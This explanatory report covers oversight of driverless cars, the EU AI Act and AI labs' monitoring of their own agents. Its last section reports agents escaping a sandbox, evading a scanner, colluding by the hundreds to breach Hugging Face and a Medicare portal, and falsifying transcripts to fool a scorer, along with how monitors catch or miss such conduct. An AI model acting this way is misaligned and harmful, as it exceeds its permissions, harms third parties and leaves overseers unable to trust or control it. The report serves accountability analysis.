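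Each car must carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant information about the automated driving. An approval authority can use these records to check a manufacturer's account of an incident, if it can obtain and read them. The requirements for recording after the car has stopped are less settled, and a British paper of September 2026 listed a manufacturer's duties at that point among the open questions.

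### Which events reach the authority

The rules require the manufacturer to watch its cars after they go on sale, a duty they call in-service monitoring and reporting. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, the accompanying guidance has templates for short-term and periodic reports, so the authority should hear about some events soon and about others in a regular summary.

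The draft's criteria for a critical event included whether an injured person needed medical attention and whether a vehicle had to be towed away. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thinks both thresholds are too low. Somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as having needed medical attention, and a light knock that breaks a sensor can leave a driverless car undrivable. The Alliance prefers the thresholds in existing American crash reporting, which its members already have systems to handle.

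Its examples are fair, but an official can discard a report about a bandage in a minute, while an event that nobody reported is harder to recover. A threshold based on injury can also exclude serious events, such as a car braking a metre too late and missing a child by luck, because nobody is injured and no tow truck is needed.

The manufacturer is also supposed to report when a car fails to reach what the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition, roughly the minimal risk condition of other rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE, the engineering society, which interprets the rules as not requiring a report if the car reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place. If this interpretation is right, the manufacturer may not have to report, under this duty, a robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction during a power cut, even if it blocks a fire engine.

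Manufacturers may be able to set some thresholds themselves. For cars, crash severity can be measured by how abruptly the vehicle's speed changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the UN rule on crash recorders in buses and heavier lorries gives no representative figure for this, and the European Commission proposed guidance that would let manufacturers of these vehicles choose their own. A loaded lorry barely slows when it hits a small car, so a figure copied from cars would miss serious crashes. But a company that sets the figure also influences how many of its crashes count as critical occurrences.

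A country may have thousands of cars on its roads that a foreign authority approved. When the rules were in draft, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph on the approval authorities' competences also covered authorities that only accept an approval. The British representative answered that it applied only to the authority that granted it. Swiss officials would then depend on a foreign authority to use those powers, and that authority may have no particular reason to worry about Swiss roads. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, or AAMVA (2026), whose members include state licensing departments, suggested an international database of incidents and software changes, which would let an authority compare what happens on its own roads with what happens elsewhere.

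### Remote assistance and other omissions

In May 2026, before the forum voted, the working group that drafted the rules listed the matters it had left for later. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these include remote assistance, connectivity, signals to people outside the car and a common vocabulary for describing where a car may drive. The group also listed provisions that need improvement, including three central parts of its monitoring scheme: the data storage system, the safety case and in-service reporting.

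Omitting remote assistance leaves a gap in the safety case. A car that requests help at a dark traffic light may seriously obstruct traffic if nobody answers for five minutes, even if it is safe when somebody answers within five seconds. An authority that examines only the car and its software learns little about how many assistants are on duty or how often they are wrong. Waymo's car in Austin passed a school bus just after an assistant had given it a wrong answer.

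Britain proposed a start in October 2026, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The paper separates remote termination, which disables the automated driving until somebody reverses the order, from remote fleet management, in which people observe the cars without driving them. Its other two categories are remote assistance and remote driving. The paper suggests agreeing on definitions first, without adding requirements. New requirements might follow, including some for how a car behaves when expected support does not arrive, which would cover the power cut in San Francisco.

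The working group's new mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on remote assistance.

A guidance document for the present rules will come sooner. The forum had it on the agenda for November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The guidance gives examples and explains what evidence an authority might expect, but creates no new obligations. It could still have a large effect, because authorities that interpret "unreasonable risk" differently might otherwise approve very different cars.

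Two other papers from October describe possible obstacles to investigating a fault. In one, Japan asked for a discussion of end-to-end systems, which leave the whole driving task to one AI model. It worries that investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find its cause. In the other, Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately from the car. An authority could then audit the system once rather than once for every car model. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear which of them is legally responsible. If a supplier wrote the software and a carmaker collects the records, neither may be able to explain a late stop without the other's help.

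### What the British Act adds

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers England, Wales and Scotland. It lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching it in case they need to intervene. The government must write safety principles intended to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a benchmark close to the UN's.

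Every authorised car needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software's developer, with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test of driving safely and legally. This company must be of good repute and have enough money to do the job. It remains responsible after the car is sold, so the buyer doesn't have to judge whether a software update has made the car drive worse.

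Some of these cars will have a user-in-charge, a person in the car who could take the controls but isn't driving. While the car drives itself, the user generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. This protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user doesn't do so within the time allowed. The user is still responsible for other things, such as insurance. British law would probably not have protected Vasquez in Tempe, because Uber employed her to watch the road and the car was still a test vehicle.

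For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a trip. The operator may also be the self-driving entity, or it could be a separate company, such as a taxi firm running cars that another company keeps up to standard. This arrangement is closer to a robotaxi service than Germany's, which makes the owner provide a qualified engineer. But a licensed operator that receives a complaint about late braking still needs the self-driving entity to repair the software.

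The Secretary of State must arrange to monitor how authorised cars perform in general, and can also require the police and local authorities to report incidents. Officials can demand information from the companies, interview their staff and search premises with a warrant. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds it, may be committing a crime, and the maximum sentence is longer if somebody dies or is seriously injured. A British company that briefed officials the way Cruise briefed California's could be prosecuted as well as lose its permit.

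If a company breaks its obligations, officials can fine it or order it to comply or to put right the harm it caused. They can also change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Separate inspectors have their own powers to investigate incidents, to find the causes and not to assign blame. Engineers may speak more freely to inspectors who are not deciding whether to fine their employer.

Most of this is still only planned. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and to allow small commercial pilots of taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026. The pilots come under a separate part of the Act, which requires the local licensing authority's consent for a service that resembles a taxi, a veto that Californian cities lack. On the department's timetable, the main scheme for authorising cars and licensing operators is not yet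 running in late 2026, so nobody can say how readily officials will use their powers. Much of the detail, including which data a company must share, must also still be set in regulations.

### A fault at pedestrian crossings

Suppose a manufacturer has 2,000 driverless cars on the road, and each meets a pedestrian at a crossing 50 times a day. When the sun is low, the software sometimes detects people late, so in 1 encounter in 10,000 the car brakes a second later than it should. Across the fleet, this happens 10 times a day. Usually the pedestrian steps back or the car stops just in time, but in 1 of every 1,000 cases of late braking, the car hits somebody.

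On average, one of the fleet's cars hits a pedestrian every 100 days. If the events are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that no car has hit anyone after 100 days. By then the fleet has braked late about 1,000 times, so the manufacturer may have about 1,000 records of the fault before the authority has any report of an injury.

Under the UN rules, what happens before the first injury depends mostly on the manufacturer. It should use its safety management system to identify the late brakings and find their cause. If it treats them as significant occurrences, or includes near misses in its periodic reports, the authority may notice the pattern. If it monitors only for crashes, it may have no pattern to report, even though it has hidden nothing.

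To show that measures of near misses can be useful, the European Commission presented tests on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large collection of recorded driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. This is encouraging, though the recordings are of human drivers, and the distance to the next vehicle is of little use for detecting the danger when a pedestrian steps out from the kerb.

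A manufacturer must send a report when its car hits someone who then needs a doctor. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend guidance on continuous improvement processes* (2026) sets out guidance proposed by the European Commission and its research centre. Under it, the manufacturer must analyse every occurrence but may close a case without making every correction it has identified. Leaving out a correction can be sensible, since software that brakes earlier in low sun may also brake for shadows. But the authority should then see the numbers behind the decision, not just a note that the case is closed.

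If the authority is not satisfied, the 1958 treaty requires the country that granted the approval to bring nonconforming cars back into conformity, which may include withdrawing the approval. Other members may ban the cars from sale and use in their own territory if road safety is at risk. But an official first has to show that the cars do not conform, and this is harder when the standard is "as good as a competent and careful driver" than when it is a brake test, because a human driver also sometimes brakes late in low sun.

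In Britain, once the Act is fully in force, the government could learn of the same 10 late brakings a day in another way. A council might receive several complaints about one crossing, or a police officer might see a car stop halfway across it. The Secretary of State could require the police and the council to report what they know, and then demand the company's records of every similar stop. If the records show that the cars no longer drive safely, officials could order the company to repair the fault by a certain date. They could also restrict the cars to certain hours until the repair is done, or suspend the authorisation if the repair would take too long.

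The British route could be faster, but only if somebody notices the problem. With 10 late brakings a day spread over a whole country, most crossings never have a second one. A frightened pedestrian may not know which company's car was involved or whom to tell, and a council may treat each complaint as an isolated mistake.

### Who should have the records?

The argument for letting manufacturers monitor themselves is strong. Only the manufacturer sees all 2,000 cars, and it knows how the software detects people, so it can probably trace the late braking to low sun sooner than any official, and it can also repair the fault. An authority that received every record from every car would need many engineers and a lot of storage, and it would still have to ask the company to explain the records.

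But because a manufacturer can lose its permit over what it reports, it has a reason to monitor less carefully than it could. A company with sensitive monitoring will also report more faults than a rival that records only crashes, which makes the rival appear safer. This can happen without any employee lying. For example, an engineer who defines late braking as a delay of one second instead of half a second will have fewer cases to report.

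AAMVA proposed that independent third parties review safety cases, and that companies publish summaries that protect confidential business information and update the cases as evidence comes in from the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside review helps, because it still depends on the reviewer's judgement. But judgement is unavoidable when the rules have no pass mark, and a reviewer whom the manufacturer doesn't employ has less reason to be lenient. A review of the safety case alone would probably not reveal the late braking, because the company can write a sound argument before anybody knows about the fault.

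Access to a random sample of the original records would help more. Suppose the fleet brakes hard at crossings 1,000 times a day, and 10 of those stops are late. In a month, 300 of its 30,000 hard stops are late. An official who examines 300 hard stops chosen at random from that month will see three late ones on average and has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

The same sample can help check whether the company reported honestly. If the company correctly reported 30 late brakings that month, a sample of 300 hard stops would contain three or more late ones only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Finding three or more would be a good reason to ask for the rest of the records, or to ask how the company defines "late". An official could watch 300 short recordings in a few days, and the company would not have to hand over its software.

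The official must choose the sample, because the company could leave out the worst stops. The company must also have kept the records, including those of stops in which nobody was hurt. Even then, the sample would miss the most dangerous cases if the software sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian at all, because a car that doesn't brake leaves no record of a hard stop.

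## The EU AI Act's division between provider and deployer

Under the UN rules for driverless cars, a manufacturer monitors its own product and a public authority audits it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also gives monitoring duties to the organisation that uses the product. The Act covers software in many fields, and its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as programs that screen job applicants or score people for loans.

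### Providers and deployers

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes the Act's definition of a provider. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A company that pays a contractor to write a program and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider, though it wrote none of the code. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

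Neither "provider" nor "deployer" means "owner". An employer that rents a screening program is its deployer, while someone who owns an AI device and uses it only at home is neither. The deployer is closest to the operator in the earlier cases.

A company can fill both roles, for instance by building a screening program for its own use. A deployer can also become a provider, for example by selling the system under its own name or modifying it substantially. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It now requires the original provider to tell such a new provider about the system's known limitations and how it fails, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An ordinary deployer has no equivalent right and relies mainly on the instructions for use.

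### Who designs the oversight and who carries it out

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. The provider decides on the oversight measures before the sale. It builds them into the system where technically feasible, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. In the terms used for the taxi's speed checker, she therefore has authority to take over as well as to report.

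The deployer chooses the overseers, according to the full text of the provision on the European Commission's web page *Article 26*. The overseers need competence, training, authority and support, but the deployer may organise its own staff as it likes to carry out the provider's measures. The deployer must monitor the system according to the instructions for use and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the provider runs the system on its own computers, the deployer may control few of these logs.

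Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system for as long as it is in use by collecting and analysing performance data, some of which may come from deployers. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The amended Act requires the Commission only to publish guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. This lets providers fit the plan to their own organisations, but it may make it harder for officials to compare different providers' monitoring.

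### A supermarket chain that screens applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain rents a program that scores job applications and passes the best ones to its recruiters. The chain appoints a personnel officer to oversee the program.

The provider has largely decided what the officer sees. If her screen shows only the applications that passed, she can reject a candidate the program overrated but cannot find a good one it turned down. A provider that offered only this screen would probably breach Article 14, though the officer may not realise that anything is missing. The chain, as deployer, decides how many hours she has for this work and whether she may stop the program without asking her manager.

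In three months the program passes 60 of 400 women and 150 of 600 men, or 15 per cent and 25 per cent. If the program were equally likely to pass women and men, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The gap is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove discrimination, since the two groups may have different experience. The officer could read rejected applications one at a time for weeks without noticing the gap, because each rejection may look reasonable. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at many decisions together and may lead to retraining the system. Discrimination often shows up only under systemic oversight, which the power to override individual scores doesn't provide.

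Comparing applicants by ethnic origin or disability is harder, because data protection law gives special protection to this information. The amended Act allows a deployer to use it to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The deployer must delete the information afterwards and may not let other parties see it, so it could presumably send the provider its findings but not the personal records behind them. The provision expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

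If the officer reports the gap, the chain must decide whether it has reason to think that the program, used as instructed, may present a risk. This includes risks to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. If so, Article 26 requires the chain to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, without undue delay, and to suspend use of the program. The chain must do this even if it hasn't proved discrimination. If it identifies a serious incident, such as a breach of EU anti-discrimination law, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

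These duties fall on the chain, not on the officer personally. If her manager tells her to keep the program running, the chain may be breaking the law, but the program will keep rejecting people. The manager has a motive to keep it running, because reading 1,000 applications by hand at five minutes each takes about 83 hours.

Like a manufacturer that monitors its own cars, the chain also has a motive not to monitor closely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimal monitoring lets an organisation plausibly claim ignorance. A chain that never compares the system's results for men and women may never have "reason to consider" that anything is wrong. The provider could prevent this by requiring a monthly comparison in the instructions for use, which the chain would have to follow. But the provider may not want to help its customers find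 reasons to suspend use of its product.

Applicants can help only a little. The chain must tell them that it uses the program, and anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the authority, but a rejected woman does not know how many men passed. The provider is better placed to find the cause. If 50 employers rent the program and the gap between men's and women's pass rates appears only at those hiring for night shifts, the provider can examine how the program treats evening work or breaks in employment. It can do this only if its monitoring plan includes collecting pass rates from its customers.

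### When the duties begin, and why cars are mostly outside them

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under EU product safety law. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. Article 72 is in another part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the same two dates.

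Some high-risk systems will remain exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the relevant date, it may go on selling the same type and model without the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers, so a supermarket chain that rents the program in 2029 may have no duties under Article 26 if another customer bought the same version in November 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

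The scope of the exemption will depend on which software updates count as significant. The exemption also gives a provider a reason to keep an old design, even when a new one would treat applicants more fairly.

Motor vehicles are on a separate list of products that have their own EU approval laws. The only parts of the amended Act that apply directly to high-risk AI in these products are its classification rule, a new article on testing in real conditions, and provisions that mostly amend other laws or deal with procedure. Articles 14, 26 and 72 don't apply directly, so a robotaxi company has no duty under Article 26 to assign an overseer to its driving software. It would have to assign one to a high-risk program it used to recruit its remote assistants.

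The European Parliament and Council of the European Union expect vehicle approval law and the other separate product laws to incorporate, in due course, requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. That range includes Article 14 but not Articles 26 or 72. For machinery, which the amendments moved to the same list as vehicles, the Commission must also write rules that reflect Article 72, and these rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments set no such deadline for cars.

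The new article on testing lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in vehicles. A provider must first agree on a testing plan with the responsible authority.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Article 14 relies on a competent person to use the stop button at the right time. Gaube and colleagues cite research in which overseers failed to detect inaccurate outputs or to intervene effectively. Waymo's remote assistant failed in this way with the school bus in Austin. Gaube and colleagues also cite evidence that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases.

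A recruiter's task is harder in one respect. A car that passes a school bus may appear on the bus's camera, but a good applicant who is rejected usually takes a job elsewhere, and the recruiter never learns that the program was wrong. She therefore gets little practice in telling good scores from bad ones.

Checking every decision can make the results worse. Suppose the program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 applications. The overseer reviews them all, corrects 40 of the mistakes, and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, which is 45, so there are now 105 mistakes. If she reviews only 200 borderline applications, which contain 60 of the mistakes, and works equally well, she corrects 24 and adds 7, leaving 83. But she will then miss every mistake the program made with high confidence, and these may include decisions that are biased towards men.

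With these invented figures, whether oversight helps depends on the overseer's skill. If she corrected 80 of the 100 mistakes when reviewing everything, only 65 would remain. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and Article 26 requires deployers to train them. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many mistakes an overseer catches. The chain could measure this cheaply by adding applications that a panel of recruiters had already judged to those she reviews, much as Waymo tests its assistants with recorded events.

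The amendments also relaxed a more general duty. Organisations that provide or use AI must now take measures to help their staff understand it, but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The stricter competence rule still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems.

### What the deployer cannot know

Reed and colleagues doubt that even a skilled overseer can govern autonomous AI. They are mainly concerned with agents, systems that receive a goal, choose the means themselves and act on other systems directly, for example by sending messages or making payments. (They use "user" for what the Act calls a deployer, and "deployer" for a company in the middle that adapts a model for a particular trade.)

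They argue that regulation holds an organisation responsible on the assumption that it knows the risks of its activity and can control them. In an AI supply chain, no organisation is in that position. The company that trains the model knows its limitations but not how a supermarket will use it. The software house that turns the model into a recruitment program knows something about recruitment but little about the model's training. The supermarket knows its jobs and applicants but not the assumptions the other two made.

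Companies in the supply chain may remain unaware of a risk for several reasons. A supplier may know of the risk and keep it confidential, or may have created it without noticing. The risk may also arise only when the parts work together, for instance if the model slightly favours fluent writing and the software house separately gives the covering letter extra weight. A contract could require suppliers to disclose what they know, but Reed and colleagues object that commercial confidentiality limits such disclosure and that buyers may not know what to ask for.

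The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the instructions for use to cover the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. The amended Act also requires a provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, except for some free and open-source components. But that agreement protects the software house, and the supermarket chain learns only what the software house puts in the instructions. Reed and colleagues add that a model developer's documentation is generic and cannot describe the risks of each use.

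In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) described how knowledge of AI in use is scattered among the companies that host models, those that build applications, the users and the people affected. At that time, incident reports came only through voluntary programmes. Stein and Dunlop wanted governments to require companies to report, and cited as a precedent the anonymised payment data that card companies send to Britain's statistics office.

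Lack of knowledge has been a weak excuse under data protection law. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had poorly understood the model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that uses a system's output is responsible for that output. This responsibility gives organisations a strong reason to question suppliers before buying a system, but it does not oblige suppliers to answer.

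### Oversight during operation

Suppose the chain replaces its screening program with an agent and tells it to fill 30 posts by March. The agent finds candidates, writes to them and arranges interviews. It discovers that people who reply within an hour are more likely to accept an offer, so it stops writing to those who take longer. Parents with small children and people who work at night drop out without receiving a score or a rejection. The personnel officer reviews a shortlist of good candidates and finds nothing to override.

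Reed and colleagues conclude that reviewers must be able to see how a system behaves while it is operating, not just review its results afterwards. Reviewers would have real-time access to logs, test results and documentation, a clear way to raise problems, and possibly the authority to suspend the system. Because no person could follow all of this, Reed and colleagues think other AI systems will almost certainly have to do much of the monitoring. The Etzionis reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars ten years earlier.

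Article 14 already requires that people be able to oversee a system during use, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a person watching a screen can do this. In the example, a fairly simple monitor could report that the agent had dropped 200 candidates for slow replies, but only if somebody thought of counting them. Reed and colleagues concede that agents may also learn to evade monitoring in pursuit of their goals.

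Microsoft, which sells AI services to businesses, funded the research through the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London. Reed and colleagues declare this and take responsibility for their views. Their main proposal, to bring suppliers under the regulation that covers their customers, would burden companies like Microsoft, so it doesn't appear to favour the sponsor. They also suggest that regulators might leave the analysis of industry-wide risks to the major AI providers, because only those companies are likely to have the expertise. This suggestion calls for more caution, since the suppliers would then help decide which of their own faults deserve attention.

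### The Commission's powers over the models underneath

Many recruitment programs will use a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for providers of these models, and its enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

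These powers concern the model, while a national authority normally supervises the recruitment program and the employer that uses it. If the same company or group of companies makes both the model and the program, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the program too, except in some fields such as products with their own safety laws. The Office can inspect the provider's premises, order access to the system and an explanation of it, and appoint independent auditors. The supermarket chain stays under national supervision unless it belongs to the same group as the provider.

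If a national authority suspects such a program of discrimination, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In the example, the program rejects about 790 people every three months, so it could reject more than 1,000 before the authority has an answer. The chain's duty to suspend the program does not depend on that answer, but someone at the chain has to decide that there is reason to suspend it.

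The unequal pass rates could come from the model, the program built on it, or the criteria the chain entered. To find out which, an investigator could prepare pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and run them through the model alone, the program as sold, and the program with the chain's criteria. If the gap appeared only in the last test, the chain could correct it the same day. If it appeared in the first, every employer using a program built on that model might have the same problem.

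## AI laboratories that monitor their own agents

The supermarket's hiring agent could write to candidates and book interviews because it was a language model connected to software tools, such as an email account and a calendar. Such an agent uses a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, and may repeat this thousands of times before a person looks at the work.

AI laboratories run the models they train as agents, both to get work done and to test what a new model can do. The same company is then the developer, owner and operator, and its employees are the users. The company chooses, builds and runs the monitor, receives its alarms and can switch it off. The European Commission can demand documents about general-purpose models, but laboratories have largely decided for themselves which of their agents to watch from hour to hour.

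### Following the whole run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and at first used only internally. Earlier models gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment it was supposed to work in, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it.

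In another case, a scanner blocked one of the model's actions, and the model pursued the same goal through steps that could each look acceptable. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

An invented example shows why the sequence of steps matters. Suppose one run in 10,000 is an attempt to get round a restriction, and each step the monitor sees is 1.3 times as likely in such a run as in an honest one. After one step, the odds of an attempt are 1.3 to 10,000, too low to justify stopping the run. After 30 steps, they are 1.3³⁰ to 10,000, or about 0.26 to 1, a probability of 21 per cent. This calculation treats each step as independent evidence. Steps in the same run usually resemble each other, so the real probability would probably be lower, but still far higher than after one step.

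OpenAI's monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines it and can override the pause if the alarm was false. A false alarm does much less harm here than in a car, which could be hit from behind if it stopped unexpectedly. But the user who judges the alarm may also be the person who most wants the work finished.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model logged into other machines assigned to its user and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to the user's colleagues, without good reason. The colleagues might have rated this as more severe. In another, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it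 did no harm only because it timed out.

Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the replay tested the safeguards only on failures OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It has kept adjusting the monitor so that it interrupts people less often.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that post on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its security staff worked out that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

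The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on sandboxes to contain them. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, so agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

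Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

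A week later, the agents' traffic brought down an internal service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service, and they took it offline and rebuilt it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

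Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but that it did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

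On 19 July another internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym altogether, 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

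OpenAI's monitoring produced an alarm in time, but somebody with the authority to act on it chose not to. If a needless stop does a hundredth of the harm that stopping a real attack prevents, a stop is justified when the chance of a real attack is above about 1 per cent, the same threshold as for the onboard checker. Staff could rarely establish on the first day that the chance was lower than that.

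OpenAI has since arranged for its most severe alerts to page someone at any hour. It now expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out as it works. The claim is plausible because, before the attack, OpenAI had used this kind of monitoring mainly on internal coding work and much less on research tests. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for, and a page would have helped only if the person who received it had acted differently from the staff on call in June.

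Agents may also tamper with the records that a monitor reads. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and the passages were easy to spot. A monitor that relies on the same records could miss more skilful falsifications.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

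Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government raised an alarm that day. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of old runs for similar incidents. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. It reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and that OpenAI told the government on 10 September in an email to an address for security tip-offs from the public.

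Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach in its own records, then waited another 29 before telling the government. The government's response took the last five. A better monitor could have found the breach sooner, but the 29-day wait resulted from a decision about disclosure.

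Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, but had learned to inform people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face had been a good monitor of OpenAI's agents because it could detect an intrusion into its own systems, which Services Australia apparently could not. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

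The government had its own reasons not to disclose the breach. On 18 September, staff in the minister's office worried that OpenAI might announce it first. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. A duty to report to the state would therefore not guarantee that the public hears quickly. The tabled documents became public because Senator Fatima Payman had requested them.

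Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests and raises an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that this let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, a large improvement on 83 days, though the alarm evidently didn't prevent the hack. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Australian government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027 and is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

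### What customers may switch on or off

The agents in both incidents ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its products. One of these is auto-review, a mode in its coding agent, Codex. Before the agent takes an action that requires special permission, another model examines the request and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested.

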